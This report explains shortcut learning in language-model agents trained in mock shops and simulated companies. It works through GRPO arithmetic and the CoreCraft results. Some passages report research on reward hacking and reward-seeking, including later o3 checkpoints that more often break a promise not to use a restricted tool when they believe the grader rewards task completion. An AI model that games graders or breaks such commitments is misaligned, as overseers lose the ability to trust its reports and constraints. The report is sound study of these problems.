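# Shortcut learning in AI agents trained on simplified environments

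## Agents, training environments and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained system relies on a rule that works in training but fails when conditions change. The AI agents in this report are language models that act in several steps and read the result of each action. Developers often train them in simplified environments such as mock shops, copied websites, text games and simulated offices, because practice on live services is costly and risky. An agent can do well in such an environment by relying on a pattern that exists only there, and then fail elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is and what reduces it.

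Suppose an agent practises shopping in a mock store. Each task is a request, such as a red cotton shirt in medium under 30 dollars. The agent types the request into a search box, opens a product from the results, picks a size and a colour, and buys it. The wanted product is usually the first result, because the designers wrote each request while looking at a product in the catalogue, and the search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query. After enough practice, the agent opens the first result and ignores the rest. When it then shops in a live store where the first result is an advertisement, it buys the wrong shirt.

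The agent in this example is invented, but the store closely resembles the one in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which has 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 requests for it, each with a target product in mind. The basic terms are easiest to explain using WebShop.

The environment is the program in which the agent acts. It keeps a state (which page is open, which options the agent has selected), accepts actions, changes the state in response and scores the result. In WebShop, an action is either a search with a text query or a click on a button. After each action the agent reads an observation, which in WebShop is the text of a search page, a results page, a product page or a page of further details. An observation rarely contains the whole state. WebShop, for example, uses a hidden list of each product's attributes in scoring. *Agentic Environment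 Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the agent cannot see the state directly and so chooses its next action from the history of observations, actions and rewards.

The reward is that score. In WebShop it lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only at the purchase:

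$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ cuts the reward when the agent buys a different kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter. A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit involves four checks, so a product of the right kind that passes three of them earns 0.75. Only a reward of 1 counts as success. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt, from the request to the purchase.

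The interface is the names, formats and layout through which the agent sees and acts on the environment. WebShop has an ordinary web page for people and a stripped-down text version, in which Yao and colleagues trained and tested all their models. Both interfaces use the same products, requests and rewards. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and passes messages between them. A scaffold is extra help from the environment, such as a list of valid actions at every step.

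WebShop is a synthetic environment, meaning that someone built it for training or testing and no real customer depends on it. It is also a simplified environment, since it leaves out much of the variety, noise and difficulty of real shopping. It has four kinds of page, no accounts and no pop-up windows, and the same query always returns the same list. A synthetic environment may simplify very little if it is a faithful working copy of a company's software. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues argue in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) that this kind of realism is a key condition for transferable skills.

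### How an agent learns from an environment

Developers train agents mainly in two ways. One is trajectory fine-tuning, in which they collect trajectories, usually from a stronger model, and train the agent to produce the recorded action at each point, given what came before it. The agent need not interact with the environment during this training. Yao and colleagues extracted 9,558 recorded clicks from about a thousand human trajectories. A model trained to imitate them completed 29.1% of the test requests, compared with 59.6% for expert human shoppers.

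In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts at a task, the environment scores them, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. The agent sees no examples of good purchases to copy. Training reinforces any behaviour that tends to come before a high reward, whether or not a designer would have approved of the reason.

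An early example comes from WebShop, where Yao and colleagues added reinforcement learning to imitation. The average reward rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The average attempt shortened from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent looked at fewer products and matched the requested options less often. When asked for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, it searched once, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size, for a reward of 0.2 out of 1. A human shopper with the same request reworded the query, opened a second product, selected the size and received the full reward.

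Later models do far better. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training raised the WebShop success rate of a model with seven billion parameters from 37% to over 85% and reduced the number of actions per attempt from over seven to around four. Attempts may have become shorter because the agent had learned to search well or because it had stopped checking what it bought, and these figures are consistent with either explanation.

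### Two conditions for a shortcut

A rule is a shortcut if it earns reward in the training environment but relies on a regularity that can change while the task stays the same. "Open the first result" is a shortcut in the invented store because it earns reward there but relies on the order of the results, which can change with the search engine even when the request is still for a red shirt. A general strategy still works when such incidental features change. The shopper's general strategy would be to compare each product page with the request.

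A baseline rule that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand shows how much the order of results can matter. The rule searches for the exact text of the request and buys the first result. It succeeded 9.6% of the time in WebShop, 19% on Amazon and 7% on eBay. It does poorly in WebShop because the wanted product was missing from the top 50 results for more than half of the requests. But a query with the product's own name nearly always puts that product first, so an agent that learns to write good queries could no longer benefit from reading the other results.

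Evidence that real agents behave this way is thin. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a WebShop episode in which two trained agents opened women's yoga shorts at the top of their results when the goal was a pair of men's shorts, but one episode does not establish a general pattern. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents favour products in the top row of a page, and that telling them to ignore position does not remove the preference. That experiment tested existing models, so it does not show whether training in a mock shop contributed to the preference.

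The second condition allows some judgement about which changes keep the task the same. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), a method for keeping useful notes between attempts, includes a "reshuffle test" for notes about WebShop. A note that the first result is always the cheapest fails, because the order varies with the query and the session. A note that the "Back to Search" button leads to an empty search page passes because it is true in every WebShop session, though it is useless on a site without that button. The outcome depends on what the tester reshuffles, and a rule that works for new products may still fail on a new page design.

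### Shortcut research before language-model agents

The term "shortcut learning" and much of the analysis come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which groups a range of known failures under that name. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The paper classifies the rules a network can learn by where they stop working. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes. The intended rule works in all these cases. According to the paper, larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because the additional data has the same biases.

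By then, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and reward, had met the problem in video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels, and compared agents' scores on training levels with their scores on new ones. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that an agent trained to play Sonic the Hedgehog relied on the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, which changed as the agent moved through the level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the full training score. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels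 by about 10%.

The best-known case came later, from CoinRun, where the coin is at the far right of every standard level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally went past the coin without collecting it. They had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result and found that training with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle a coin anywhere in it.

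The clearest demonstration of a shortcut comes from *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024). The researchers trained an agent to find objects such as a fridge or a bed in simulated houses where kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. They kept furniture and surfaces otherwise identical from house to house, so that only wall colour could explain a change in results. In new floor plans, the agent found its target in 68% of attempts when the wall colours matched those in training, but in only 30% when the target's room had a different colour.

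The most telling result came from moving the learned colour to another room. Success fell further, but the attempts became shorter. An agent looking for the bed walked to the room with green walls, now the living room, and stopped there. When no room had the learned colour, it explored much of the house before failing. Confusion over the new paint alone would not explain why the agent gave up sooner when another room had the learned colour.

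These experiments show that training can produce shortcuts, and they provide methods for finding them. They are weaker evidence of how often a language model will learn one. Hoftijzer and colleagues used only 20 training houses and a perfect link between colour and room. The game-playing networks were trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about shops and bedrooms before it first attempts a task.

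### Failures that look like shortcuts

A low score outside the training environment has several possible causes, and the remedies differ.

In reward hacking, the agent exploits a flaw in the grader to obtain reward without doing the task. Geirhos and colleagues count such cases as shortcuts, including a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose, but it is more useful to separate reward hacking from shortcut learning. The CoinRun agent did collect the coin in training, and the designers wanted to reward exactly that, so a better grader would have changed nothing. When hacking is suspected, the grader needs examining. Yao and colleagues re-scored samples of human trajectories by hand and found their automatic reward somewhat too strict, since it gave expert shoppers 81.5 points where a person gave 89.9. That result is reassuring about honest shoppers, but it doesn't show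 what an agent might find after thousands of attempts against the same grader.

Forgetting means that training erases an ability the model had before. After long practice in a mock shop, an agent may call unfamiliar tools less accurately than it did at the start, even though it isn't relying on any cue from the shop. To detect this, researchers need the same model's scores from before training. A drop from those scores is necessary for a finding of forgetting but does not prove it, because a newly learned shortcut can also replace a better habit. The trajectories help distinguish the two, because an agent with a shortcut tends to do something specific and wrong, like walking to the green living room.

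Sometimes an agent fails because it never had the skill a task needs. *HarnessX* (2026) reports WebShop agents that treated "wine" and "red" as incompatible colours, and such colour errors made up 17% of the failures it classified. An agent that lacks a skill also fails in the training environment, on every task that needs it, whereas a shortcut succeeds there. *ARLArena* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, agents still sometimes buy too early, choosing a product that does not meet every requirement, and attributes this to incomplete tracking of the requirements. A habit of quick purchases that training had rewarded would look much the same, so such cases are hard to classify.

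### What three kinds of test can reveal

The simplest test gives the agent new tasks in the environment where it trained, and its results are called held-in. Yao and colleagues set aside 500 of their requests for such a test. New tasks can reveal memorised answers but little else, because the regularity behind a shortcut holds for them too. In the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, every new CoinRun level had its coin at the far right, so an agent that only knew how to run right would have passed. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and colleagues (2018) similarly argued that generated levels stop an agent from depending on particular levels, but that it can still overfit to patterns in how the program generates them.

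Another approach keeps the tasks and changes the interface. A perturbation changes the environment's surface but not the task or its solution, for example by reordering a list, moving a button or renaming a tool. Song and colleagues formalised this test by holding the rules of the game fixed and varying only the observations. A large drop in performance suggests that the agent relied on something on the surface. The inference is strongest when the experimenter moves the suspected cue, as with the green walls, because an agent using the shortcut should then make one particular mistake. An unfamiliar format can also hurt a model that has had no training in the environment, so the drop is better evidence of a shortcut when the untrained model shows a smaller one. Testers find only the regularities they think of changing, and relabelling can't expose a shortcut that relies on how the environment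 behaves, such as a shop where no product is ever out of stock.

Finally, researchers can test the agent in an environment that was not used in training. Results from such an environment are called held-out, and transfer is the change, positive or negative, that training causes in them. Developers ultimately care about transfer, but it is a poor way to diagnose what the agent learned. Held-out scores may fall because the agent learned a shortcut, because it forgot something, or because the new environment requires a skill that training did not cover. A rise in scores can hide a shortcut if the shortcut hurts performance less than everything else the agent learned helps it.

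It also matters how different the other environment is. The WebShop agent with both kinds of training succeeded on 25% of requests on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its 28.7% on WebShop. The products and search engine were new, but software converted the live pages into WebShop's plain text format, so the agent used the same interface. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't depend on WebShop's catalogue, but little evidence about whether it depended on the page format. The term "held out" can also mislead. In *AgentOPSD* (2026), agents train on two collections of questions and are tested on five others described as held out, using the same search tool for all of them. By the distinctions above, this is closer to testing on new tasks in the same environment.

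### Environments and benchmarks that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Many of the programs below serve both as benchmarks and as training environments.

- WebShop is the mock shop described above.
- *ALFWorld* (2020) presents household chores as text, for example to heat an object and put it in a given place.
- *BabyAI* (2018) is a small grid world of coloured balls, boxes, doors and keys, with instructions in a simple artificial language.
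- SciWorld, in full *ScienceWorld* (2022), is a text simulation with 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as changing the state of a substance.
- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back.
- TextCraft, which *ADaPT* (2023) introduced, asks the agent to make items from the game Minecraft by following recipes, with up to ten irrelevant recipes mixed in.
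- SearchQA requires the agent to answer questions with the help of a search engine, over at most four turns in the version that *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses.
- WebArena consists of working websites, among them a shop, a forum and a site for joint software development, which researchers can run on their own machines, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes.
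- OSWorld sets tasks in real desktop applications on a virtual computer.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, measures whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs.
- τ²-bench simulates customer service: the agent must follow a company's policy while it talks to a simulated customer, who in some tasks can also operate the system.

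## How training can reward a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives a score for each attempt but no information about the reasoning behind it. Suppose an agent in a mock shop buys the first search result without reading anything. In another attempt, the agent reads four product pages, compares each with the request, and buys the first result because it fits best. Both attempts end with the right shirt and earn a reward of 1, so training strengthens both strategies. Their rewards differ only on tasks where one strategy succeeds and the other fails.

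If the training tasks include no such case, the rule the agent learns can depend on which features are most salient. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalise. Position is among the easiest features to pick up in a list of search results.

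### How GRPO scores an attempt

The comparison in GRPO takes the form of an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the actions in an attempt. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, apply it to agents that take several steps. For attempt $i$ in a group of $N$ attempts at one task, with total reward $R_i$, the advantage is

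$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

Subtracting the group mean makes the advantage positive only for above-average attempts. When every attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary, puts tasks with large and small differences in reward on a similar scale. If four attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65.

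Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. As Liu and colleagues note, many environments report only success or failure at the end, so a careless click and a correct choice of size get the same credit for a good purchase. The full training objective also limits how much one update can change an action's probability, and it penalises the agent for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. That penalty helps preserve the reference model's habits, good or bad.

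### An invented shop

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In a mock shop, the first search result is the right product in a share $1 - q$ of the tasks, and an agent can use one of two strategies. "Click first" succeeds on all of those tasks and none of the others. "Read and compare" succeeds 85% of the time on every task, because the agent sometimes misreads a page.

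At $q = 0.10$, the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and careful reading 85%. An algorithm that prefers the shortcut is working correctly, because the shortcut earns more reward. The two strategies have equal expected reward at $q = 0.15$. In another shop, which lists ten results in random order, clicking the first result succeeds 10% of the time and reading still succeeds 85% of the time. A developer could therefore remove the shortcut's advantage by mixing the two shops, with just over 6% of the tasks drawn from the shop with random order.

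GRPO moves the break-even point. If the agent uses the two strategies equally often and the groups are large, 92.5% of attempts succeed when the first result is right. The standard deviation is then 0.263, so "click first" has an advantage of $(1 - 0.925)/0.263$, or about +0.285. When the first result is wrong, 42.5% succeed and the standard deviation is 0.494, so its advantage is about −0.860. If the first result is wrong with probability $q$, these balance when $0.285(1 - q) = 0.860q$, at about $q = 0.25$.

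| Share of tasks where the first result is wrong ($q$) | Success of "click first" | Success of "read and compare" | Average advantage of "click first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 85% | +0.17 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 85% | +0.06 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 85% | −0.06 |
| 0.90 (random order) | 10% | 85% | −0.75 |

Between $q = 0.15$ and $q = 0.25$, GRPO strengthens the strategy that earns less, because it divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without this division, the shortcut's advantage would be +0.075 on the easy tasks and −0.425 on the others, and the break-even point would return to 0.15. Nearly every attempt at an easy task succeeds, so the rewards vary little and the division multiplies the advantage by 3.8, compared with 2.0 on the other tasks. In this shop, the shortcut also looks better on the easy tasks, because only the careful reader fails them. The developer would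 now need to draw about 19% of the tasks from the shop with random order.

Smaller groups weaken this effect. With eight attempts per task, all eight succeed in about 54% of the groups on easy tasks, and those groups contribute nothing. The break-even point falls to about $q = 0.18$.

These amounts of variation are small, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure. Their case was easier, because running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward on the standard levels. But the calculation also assumes that the agent must use one strategy in both shops. If the shop with random order has a different logo, the agent can learn to read there and click the first item in the original shop. It would then still fail in a live store that looked like the original.

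### The same structure in a real model

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the invented shop. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36+22)×6. Each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options, but the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. In separate training runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

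To test whether a model relied on the suggestion, the researchers gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured whether its answer changed with the suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Even a suggestion that is right only half the time is useful to a model that would do worse without it. Guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, and so small a model may not start far above that when it does the arithmetic itself. Similarly, in the mock shop, an agent that read correctly only 60% of the time would earn more by clicking first until $q$ reached 0.40. Shortcuts therefore have a greater advantage when the agent is weak or the task is hard.

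The paper describes such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If the way of measuring a trait stays fixed, one training update changes the trait's average level $T$ by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely, even when the reward never mentions it. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that merely went along with good answers became more common, and one that went along with bad answers became rarer. A trait that no answer showed could not change at all.

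### Speed, habit and imitation

Developers often add a length penalty to the reward, which can favour a shortcut. Suppose that each step in the invented shop lowers the reward by 0.01, that clicking first takes four steps and that reading takes ten. The shortcut gains 0.06 over reading, and the break-even point on plain reward moves from $q = 0.15$ to $q = 0.21$. Such penalties can have a good purpose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes a penalty on the length of final answers in conversational training, which the company added because its automated judge preferred long responses. In a shop, the same kind of penalty would also lower the agent's reward when it checks the size.

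The starting model matters because training can strengthen only what the agent tries. For the two strategies in the shop, if each update changes probabilities in proportion to the advantages, the covariance in the Price equation equals the share of attempts that click first multiplied by their average advantage. GRPO adds another effect because the mix of strategies also changes the standard deviations. At $q = 0.20$, reading earns 85% and clicking first earns 80%. With large groups, GRPO moves the agent towards reading only if the agent initially clicks first in fewer than about 19% of its attempts. Above that share, GRPO moves it towards the shortcut. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the starting model shapes what later training reinforces.

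Experiments on learned habits have had more mixed results. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used a game in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Where habit and evidence conflicted, training moved decisions towards the better choice in all six combinations of training objective and group size, even though most rewarded games involved the key. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting models and the best possible policy. However, the hammer was already a familiar option for these models. When the researchers varied how rare that option was, training did worse than no training in one test. Training can therefore overcome a starting habit if the agent tries the alternative often enough to see it succeed.

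Trajectory fine-tuning involves no reward, but it has the same ambiguity. Suppose a strong model reads every page carefully and then opens the first result. If the recording keeps only its actions and the right product always comes first, "open the best match" and "open the first result" predict the same final action, so both give equally low training loss. Similarly, if every trajectory uses the same button names and page layout, an agent can learn to depend on them without increasing its training loss (a later section examines the evidence on action names).

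### What varied training favours

A shortcut that depends on one shop should do worse when training covers many shops. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

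The first part of this prediction is intuitive when the total number of attempts is fixed. If an agent makes 10,000 attempts in a single shop, every attempt can reinforce a rule that works only in that shop. If it instead makes 100 attempts in each of 100 shops, such a rule can be reinforced by at most 100 attempts, while careful reading can be reinforced by all 10,000. This argument holds only if practice in one shop improves the agent's behaviour in the others.

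*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler toy model, sets out assumptions under which reward-seeking wins. In the model, the agent makes each attempt either by reasoning about how to obtain reward or by using a heuristic suited to the particular environment. Each approach improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Habits and skills carry over in part to other environments, but progress with one approach does not improve the other. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win because it starts out more successful or improves faster. Adding environments helps it further if it is useful on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills. Reasoning about reward can then become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

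The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic, particularly the complete separation of the two skills, and proposes testing them on small models built for the purpose. In a comment, a reader objects to the main assumption, arguing that motives tied to a particular context may make the most effective strategies there easier to notice and learn. Reasoning about reward would then have no general advantage.

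Anecdotal evidence suggests that habits carry over. Some of Reflection's training tasks required the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. After this training, the agent also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The company reduced the problem by adding graders that penalised these questions. The report includes no controlled comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the habit came from those tasks.

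A strategy that works in every training environment may not be the one the designers intended, because the environments may share more than the task. Suppose 100 mock shops have different layouts, catalogues and rankings, but all score a purchase by its attributes, options and price. The rule "work out what the checker tests and satisfy it" succeeds in all of them. An agent that follows this rule reads product pages carefully, but it has no reason to check whether the seller is genuine, because none of the checkers test for that. The rule is also a shortcut by the definition used here, because it relies on a match between what the checker rewards and what the user wants, and new layouts don't change that match.

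### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for reward-seeking, which it defines as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw out of narrow habit, without considering the grader. For example, it might always mark difficult software tests to be skipped. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

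When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented articles and textbook passages. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the user or developer preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, each will favour the style it believes the grader prefers, and the size of the difference between their code measures reward-seeking. Giving the grader and the user or developer opposite preferences also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the documents merely brought one style to mind.

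The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among other authorities changed little. The effect extended to honesty. In one coding task, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish without it. Apollo Research's paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

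The measure also behaved as expected on models with known tendencies. On short programming tasks, three models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each sided most with the authority they had been trained to please. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack shifted by an average of 86 points towards the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These results make it more likely that the trend in o3 reflects a real change in what the model acts on.

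The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both studies compared stages of training in existing models and did not vary the number of environments while holding compute constant, so they don't show whether a greater variety of environments itself makes a model more likely to seek reward.

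## The case for realistic environments

If training strengthens any rule that earns reward, one remedy is to train agents in environments where shortcuts fail for the same reasons they fail in real work. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI make this case in their paper on CoreCraft, a simulated computer-parts retailer. They write that many agent benchmarks use simplified simulations, synthetic data or contrived tasks, and that agents trained on these may learn "environment-specific heuristics rather than generalizable problem-solving strategies". They argue that realistic work should instead teach skills that carry over to other jobs, such as doing steps in the right order, applying a company's rules and noticing when information is missing.

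In a post about CoreCraft, Surge AI calls current environments "often too sterile to be useful". Some put everything the agent needs into the prompt, so the agent never has to look for anything. Others use data that the agent's actions do not change, or tools that never fail. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells training environments, as its *New Frontier data and RL environments, off the shelf* describes.

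*SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, raises the same concern as Surge AI. It judged that 12 of 66 papers had tested their agents in contrived or overly simplified environments, and it recommends training and testing in the most realistic environment feasible. The count shows how common such environments are, but not how much they harm transfer.

### From small pages to working websites

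Web environments have become much more realistic since World of Bits (2017), which used small artificial pages, each built for an exercise such as clicking a particular button or choosing a date. WebShop (2022) used real product listings. Later environments run working software. WebArena has 812 long tasks, according to Mehta and colleagues. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm in which agents browse the web, write code and message simulated coworkers. When it appeared in 2024, the best agents completed 24% of its 175 tasks on their own. Developers now also copy live sites, as *Fara-1.5* (2026) did with GitHub and Allrecipes.

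How realistic an environment seems depends on what it is compared with. Mehta and colleagues cite the WebArena and OSWorld papers when criticising simplified benchmarks, but elsewhere in their own paper they list both benchmarks as realistic.

Realism also combines several properties. For example, a copy of an online shop can look exactly like the original but have buttons that do nothing. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) emphasises "behavioural depth" over the number of environments, and describes twelve training worlds for agents that operate software. According to Microsoft's announcement of the project, ten of these cover whole domains in depth, and the other two each give practice with a single control, such as a date picker, in many forms. Those two don't represent whole jobs, so even this project combines realism with practice on specific weaknesses.

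### The CoreCraft company

CoreCraft contains over 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty policies and promotions. The agent works in customer support and has 23 tools. Some search the records, and others change them, for example by processing a return. Changes persist for the rest of the attempt, so later searches reflect them. To answer a single question about a faulty part, the agent may need the order, the product, the warranty terms and the delivery date.

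The designers deliberately left flaws in the data. Timestamps conflict, records are incomplete, and searches return a limited number of results without indicating that there are more. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, a list of specific criteria that a good answer must meet. One criterion requires the response to identify that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card.

Mehta and colleagues' case for realism is partly a case for varied, difficult tasks. Their main design principle is that every record and tool should support such tasks. They did not try to make the company as large or lifelike as possible, and they prefer a smaller world with such tasks to a larger one with trivial tasks.

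### Finding every November order

One task asks for all orders of a product in November. The search tool returns at most ten orders per call. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set the limit to ten and received exactly ten orders, the earliest from 18 November. It treated these as the complete list and reported its answer.

A list that exactly fills the limit and stops partway through the month has probably been cut off. The agent can find the missing orders by searching again for orders up to 18 November, then moving the end date back each time until a search returns fewer than ten. It also has to check 18 November itself, because the tool may have left out other orders from that day.

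Surge AI shows this method in a related task, counting recent orders for four motherboards. Claude Opus 4.6's first search for one of them found ten orders, the earliest from 9 November. It then searched for earlier orders and found ten more, going back to 20 October, and a third search found one more, for a total of 21. GPT-5.2 recognised the limit this time, but it said the count was impossible and referred the employee to a colleague.

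In a simplified retailer where no product has more than ten orders, accepting the first list of results always works and takes fewer steps than checking, so training would not discourage this shortcut. The shortcut fails in CoreCraft, which is the best argument for this kind of environment. But it fails because CoreCraft limits the number of results, and a toy shop with three products and the same limit would also expose it. Liu and colleagues found that the realism of training environments did not predict transfer, a result that the next section examines.

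Another failure involved a real shortcut. A customer reported that the cooling fans in a new computer did not turn on, and an employee asked the agent, Gemini 3 Flash, to include the order's return status in its answer. The company accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, but the order record showed only that the computer had arrived, not when. The agent apparently took 5 November from the shipment number, ship-251105-676, and drafted an email telling the customer that the return period had ended. The shipping records gave the delivery date as 13 November, so the customer still had three days left on 1 December, the date in the task. In a tidier environment, where every parcel arrived on the date in its number, this guess would always have been right.

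Realistic environments can also have their own regularities. CoreCraft's help articles are searchable only by exact text, so "monitor" finds the right guide but "monitor resolution" finds nothing. GPT-5.2 tried nine phrases in one task without success. An agent trained there could learn to search with single words, which would work poorly with a search engine that benefits from more detail. Surge AI points out that some workplace search tools behave the same way, but the habit suits only those tools.

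These failures date from early 2026, when the best model passed 30.8% of CoreCraft's tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 77.4% on CoreCraft, according to the leaderboards published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a later benchmark of tax work.

### What an explicit identifier leaves untested

A single simplification can make a task much easier for agents. Calendar Gym is a scheduling environment from Turing, another company that sells training environments. It runs on OpenEnv, open-source software that gives environments a common interface, and OpenEnv's maintainers discuss it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named explicit calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

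The original report, Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), gives the exact figures as 89% and 41% for one scenario, in which the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. If the task supplies the identifier, the agent can copy it into the tool call. Otherwise it has to list the calendars, distinguish Bob's project calendar from his personal and development calendars, and use the right identifier. Some agents took the first match without checking it, and others invented an identifier.

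Taking the first match resembles buying the first search result. A benchmark that always supplies identifiers would miss this weakness and overstate how well an agent can manage a calendar. But the result provides no evidence about training, because Turing tested existing agents and did not train one group with identifiers and another with descriptions. Turing also does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so the gap may be a different size for other agents.

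### What training in CoreCraft changed

CoreCraft does provide evidence about training. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They used GRPO for one pass through the training tasks, with 16 attempts per task, each in its own copy of the company.

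After each attempt, a language model compared the agent's final response with the rubric. The reward was the share of criteria that the response met:

$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}}$$

The pass rate counts only responses that meet every criterion, so a response that meets six of eight earns a reward of 0.75 but does not pass.

| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
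|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, 150 held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | +11.39 |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
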